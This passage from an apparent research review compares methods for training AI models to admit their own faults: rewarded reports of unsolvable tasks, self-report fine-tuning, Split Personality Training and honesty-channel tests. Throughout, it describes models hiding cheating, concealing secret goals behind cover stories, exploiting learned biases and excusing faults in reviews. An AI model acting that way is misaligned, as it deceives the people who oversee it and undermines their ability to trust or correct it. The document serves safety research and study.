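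Suppose effort costs 0.2, the monitor catches 30% of hidden cheating, cheating and hiding cost 0.1 in total, and a report pays 0.7. The table shows what the agent can expect when the developer checks none, 19% or half of the reports:

| Chance that the task is unsolvable | Honest work | Hidden cheating | Report, none checked | Report, 19% checked | Report, half checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
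| 20% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Without checks, the agent's best strategy is to report a task as unsolvable even when it has an 80% chance of being solvable, which is a form of over-confession. If the developer checks half of the reports, the agent works honestly on that task but cheats on one with a 50% chance of being solvable, because reporting it as unsolvable has become too risky. Checking about 19% of reports avoids both problems in this example. The agent then works on tasks that are probably solvable, reports the others and never gains by cheating.

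An agent that reports a broken task gives up the reward for cheating, so a large enough reward for reporting can make honesty the better option from the start. An agent trained with confessions, by contrast, can collect 0.60 for hidden cheating and then earn a second reward for admitting it. Rewarding reports requires the agent to recognise that a task is probably impossible before it cheats, while confessions work only after the fact but cover any fault the agent can describe.

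Hochberg's result is theoretical, and a developer would find it hard to choose the right reward. The reward for a report has to exceed the value of hidden cheating, which depends on how often the monitor misses cheating. The developer can't learn that rate from the monitor's own records.

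## Does training on simple admissions carry over to serious ones?

Rewarding confessions requires a judge to score each one. A developer can instead write examples of honest admissions and train the model to imitate them, a method called supervised fine-tuning. One example might contain a letter of 212 words, the question "Is this letter under 200 words?" and the reply "No, it has 212." Training makes each token of that reply more probable, regardless of what the model would have written on its own, so no judge is needed.

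A developer can write an honest admission only for a fault they know about. They can easily check a word count, but the most serious faults are ones a model hides, such as pursuing a goal its user knows nothing about. Training a model to imitate written admissions is therefore most useful if practice at admitting simple mistakes also makes it more willing to admit serious ones.

### From wrong answers to hidden goals

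Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested this with a method they call self-report fine-tuning:

1. GPT-4.1 wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and another model checked the answers.
2. Each question went into two examples, one in which the model answers correctly and one in which it answers wrongly.
3. In both examples, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.
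4. GPT-4.1 trained on these 770 examples three times, imitating both the answers and the replies.

They then gave the model four long tasks, such as planning a trip or tutoring a user. In half of the conversations, they also instructed the model to pursue a goal that worked against the user's interests and to keep that goal secret. Afterwards they questioned the model about itself ten times per conversation. The training examples had contained no hidden goals or orders to conceal anything.

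The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of hidden goals the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. Each topic had two questions. In the last column, the untrained GPT-4.1 did the tasks and the trained copy answered the questions about them.

| Topic of the questions | GPT-4.1 before training | After training | Trained copy reporting on untrained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
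| Hidden goals | 0.00 and 0.02 | 0.98 and 0.96 | 0.90 and 0.93 |
| Honesty and transparency | 0.03 and 0.13 | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.86 and 0.81 |
| Following its rules | 0.13 and 0.02 | 0.89 and 0.81 | 0.87 and 0.70 |
| Causing harm | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.32 and 0.55 | 0.22 and 0.51 |

A model that claimed a hidden goal in every conversation would score 0.67, and the results on hidden goals are far better than that. When the researchers asked directly about such goals, the trained model made false admissions at most 1% of the time. The answers about harm are worse than if the model had always confessed, partly because some of the goals were undesirable but not clearly harmful.

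A monitor given the conversations without the hidden instructions detected nothing in three of the four tasks, but Li and colleagues had chosen tasks that are difficult for monitors.

They also tested whether the model would reveal its goal. They divided each goal into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least five of ten rounds of questions. Before training, GPT-4.1 revealed none, even when the researchers inserted an admission into the conversation as if the model had made it. After training, it revealed 100% of the details in one task, 55% in two others and 28% in the fourth.

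In a harder version, the instructions also gave the model an innocent cover story, and the shares fell to 95%, 40%, 7% and 13%. Li and colleagues count only the drop from 55% to 7% as a real change, but with only 20 conversations per task, a fall from 28% to 13% could be real too.

#### Honesty or disobedience?

The hidden goal was still in the model's instructions when it was questioned. To answer truthfully, the model had to disobey an order to keep the goal secret, so training might have made it less obedient instead of more honest. Some evidence supports this. In a separate test where a developer's instructions conflicted with a user's, GPT-4.1 followed the developer 72% of the time before training and 61% after.

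Training probably did more than make the model disobedient. The model still followed the order to pursue the hidden goals about as often as before, but it disregarded the order to deny them. A cleaner test would use a model with a reason to lie other than an instruction.

The model's admissions also depended on how the researchers asked. It revealed the most when they started with a multiple-choice question and then moved to open ones. When they started with an open question about its goal, it more often denied having one or refused to answer. Part of what the model learned was evidently the wording of its training examples. In some of the published conversations, it answers "Are there other details to this objective?" with "Yes, my last reply was accurate", a phrase from those examples that doesn't fit the question.

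### Training a model to lie first

Li and colleagues could control which parts of an example the model imitated. For each example, training minimized

w₁ × (−log p(answer)) + w₂ × (−log p(reply))

where p is the probability the model gives to that text, and each weight w is 0 or 1. In the main experiment both weights were 1, so the model learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. Setting w₁ to 0 left the wrong answers in the conversation but trained only the admissions. The model then revealed no details of its hidden goals in any task, and it admitted having one much less often in two of them.

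This fits how GPT-4.1 behaved before training. It already judged the truth of answers shown to it correctly about 99% of the time, so examples of admissions had almost nothing to correct. After training on the false answers alone, it was correct only 72% of the time, so learning to give false answers had also made its reports less truthful. Training on honest replies as well had to reverse this, and the change seems to have spread to other kinds of concealment.

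A further experiment used very hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Most of the carry-over disappeared when the training examples correctly called that answer false, but much of it returned when they called it true, as the model apparently believed. Training therefore seems to carry over mainly when it teaches the model to report what it believes.

#### The cost in wrong answers

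Developers probably wouldn't want to release a model that has practised giving false answers. In *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested GPT-4.1 on factual questions it normally gets right. After training with the original recipe, it got 43% of them wrong. Li and colleagues had found no significant loss on three difficult tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge, at least when the model reasoned step by step, so the damage may be greatest for short factual answers.

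Chaurasia and colleagues tried to avoid it by training the model to admit its own mistakes. They asked GPT-4.1 each question ten times and kept those it got right in 40% to 80% of attempts. One version of the training used wrong answers that the model had never given, and the other used wrong answers that it had:

| Wrong answers used in training | Errors on questions GPT-4.1 normally gets right | Admissions under pressure |
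| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplied from elsewhere | 48% | 48 points |
| The model's own | 11% | 5 points |

The last column comes from a test in which the model was told to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake. It shows how much more often the model called the answer false when it was false than when it was true. Training the model on its own mistakes preserved its accuracy (the untrained model got 9% wrong when retested), but the trained model was no more honest than the untrained one when told to conceal mistakes. It also did much worse at admitting hidden goals.

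Li and colleagues find that carry-over is strongest when training teaches the model to write answers it would not otherwise have given, as do Chaurasia and colleagues. Their results can look contradictory because they use opposite terms for the same recipe. Li and colleagues write that the wrong answers must be on-policy, meaning that the model has learned to produce them, while Chaurasia and colleagues call the recipe off-policy because the answers originally came from elsewhere.

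It isn't clear why training a model to admit its own mistakes works so poorly. The model may believe the mistakes, in which case admitting them teaches it nothing about lying. If so, mistakes it makes less often should work better, but those it made 13% of the time worked no better than those it made 65% of the time. However, the model sometimes gives the answers in both sets, so the comparison can't rule out a difference between an honest mistake and a statement the model knows to be false.

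### A reviewer with its own weights

Split Personality Training, the method of Dietz and colleagues, also uses imitation but keeps it away from the answer. Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives, x, by a table of weights, W. The adapter adds a second, much smaller set of weights:

output = Wx + s × BAx

Training changes only A and B, which have no effect when s is 0. While the model answers the user, s is 0, so the layer computes exactly what it did before training. A program sets s to 1 only for the review and deletes the review before the user's next message, so the review can't affect later answers. This training could still affect the model's answers if the developer used the reviews to decide which answers to reward in further training.

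To produce the examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault, such as flattering a user about an essay. The model to be trained answered under each set. Claude then read both answers and both sets of instructions, and wrote a first-person review with a pass or fail verdict. Comparing the answers helped it identify faults that a reader of only one might miss.

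Dietz and colleagues removed everything close to exploiting a reward from the training topics for one version, leaving only seven, such as harmful instructions and oversimplified explanations. This was one of the two versions that reached 96% accuracy on the Llama model with implanted biases, so the skill had carried over to a kind of fault missing from the examples. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy was 93.9% on training topics and 90.6% on others.

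Made-up statistics were an exception, which the reviewers recognised very poorly unless the training had included that topic. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may represent that it is flattering a user, but may not represent a figure it makes up as false. An invented repair deadline would be this kind of fault.

#### Faults described but excused

Often, the review accurately described how the answer exploited a bias, but argued that doing so was legitimate in this case and passed the answer. A reviewer of the boiler letter might similarly write that the letter hints at legal action, but that a landlord who ignores a broken boiler deserves it.

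Dietz and colleagues infer that the reviews are more accurate than the verdicts. The difference can't be large for the best version, which passed only 3.4% of the faulty answers. Versions that kept the adapter off while the model reread its answer passed more of them, as many as 22% in one case. Reading those versions' reviews could reveal many faults that counting verdicts would miss.

The reviewer could also describe faults without an answer to review. When Dietz and colleagues switched on the adapter in an empty conversation and asked about trained habits, the model often listed its implanted biases, such as encouraging people to vote whenever politics comes up. These confessions were easier to check than most about a model's general behaviour, because the researchers knew what the model had learned.

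### Correcting lies or creating an honest channel

Researchers hope that training on self-reports will work in one of two ways. It might make the model more honest in general by correcting a tendency to lie. Or it might create a separate, marked part of the output where the model is honest even if it lies elsewhere. The written reasoning of some models already resembles this. These models may openly plan to cheat in their reasoning and then conceal the cheating in their answer, perhaps because training has never rewarded them for hiding it in the reasoning.

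The difference matters for a model that has strong reasons to lie to users. Correction would have to overcome those reasons everywhere, while a channel would only have to be free of them. Several experiments could tell the two apart:

- Train on self-reports that the model already gets right. If this does nothing, the benefit depends on having lies to correct.
- Give one copy its examples in a specially marked block and another copy the same examples as replies to an ordinary question. A separate channel should give the marked block an advantage.
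- Train the model to lie in its normal replies but to be honest about the same facts in the block. If the lies spread to the block, it isn't a separate channel.

Li and colleagues' results favour correction, since their training worked only after it had given the model something to correct. In November 2025, Wang and other researchers at Anthropic ran versions of the other two experiments as part of a wider comparison of honesty techniques. They used five test settings, and in three of them the models had learned to lie through training. Before the researchers applied any of the techniques, the models were honest 27% of the time.

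Training on self-reports raised this to 52%. Training on general examples of honesty raised it to 65%, the best result, according to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the study. Self-report training therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from general honesty training.

A marked block gave no further advantage. The researchers trained models to write in an unusual style inside the block, and even to lie outside it in reply to the same questions. None of this worked better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it to use the block. In some cases, the model told the same lies inside the block as outside it.

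*Ablating Split Personality Training*, a follow-up by a member of Dietz's team, supports the same conclusion. It found that requesting the review as an ordinary user question worked as well as introducing a new, honest personality, and made training two to three times faster. The method still provides an honest output alongside a dishonest one, because the Llama model keeps denying its faults whenever the adapter is off. But this separation comes from the added weights, and apparently not from the model treating one part of its text differently.

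The evidence on confessions is hard to interpret because OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions even before training, so there was little dishonesty to correct.

#### How far honesty carries over

Research on lie detectors, which classify a model's statements as lies or not, suggests that carry-over may be limited. In *Liars' Bench* (2025), cited in an Anthropic post on lie detection, Kretschmar and colleagues found that detectors fail to generalize from one type of lie to another. Admitting a lie is a different task from detecting one, but a model trained to admit some kinds of lie might also have trouble admitting others.

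The choice of test models can also skew the results. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that models trained to lie often don't believe the opposite of what they say, which lying requires. If training on a falsehood has changed what a model believes, an honest report will repeat the falsehood, and the test will count it as a lie. This could make honesty training look less effective than it is. The paper also presents 13 models whose written reasoning confirms that they know the truth, which would be a better basis for such comparisons.

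### Imitation and reward compared

| | Self-report fine-tuning | Split Personality Training | Rewarded confessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main cost | 770 short examples with known answers | About 2,000 to 3,200 reviews by a stronger model, for the Llama model | A judge's score for each confession during training |
| Risk to the answer | Many more factual errors | None while the adapter is off | Possible side effects, since the same weights write both |
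| Serious faults tested | Hidden goals stated in the instructions | Biases learned in training | Cheating, broken instructions and made-up facts |

Self-report fine-tuning requires by far the fewest resources, and a developer can keep it from affecting the original model's answers by training a copy and using it only to answer questions about the original's work. The first table shows that this arrangement still detected most hidden goals. However, the copy revealed fewer details in one task and no longer resisted the cover stories. Split Personality Training needs more elaborate examples, and its most accurate versions must reprocess the whole conversation for each review.

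A model trained to imitate examples has no score to exploit, but it will also copy mistakes in the examples. When Li and colleagues reversed just 10% of the honest replies, the training carried over less. If an outside model writes the reviews used as examples, the model being trained may also learn to predict what an outsider would write about the text.

Rewards can train a model to admit faults for which nobody has written an example admission, since the judge only has to check an admission after the model makes it. But the model has to make some admissions before a reward can reinforce them. GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden goal in reply to the main question before its training, and in 6,000 attempts the Llama model never admitted exploiting a bias. For models like these, a developer could first train the model to imitate example admissions, then use a reward to make its admissions more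 accurate.
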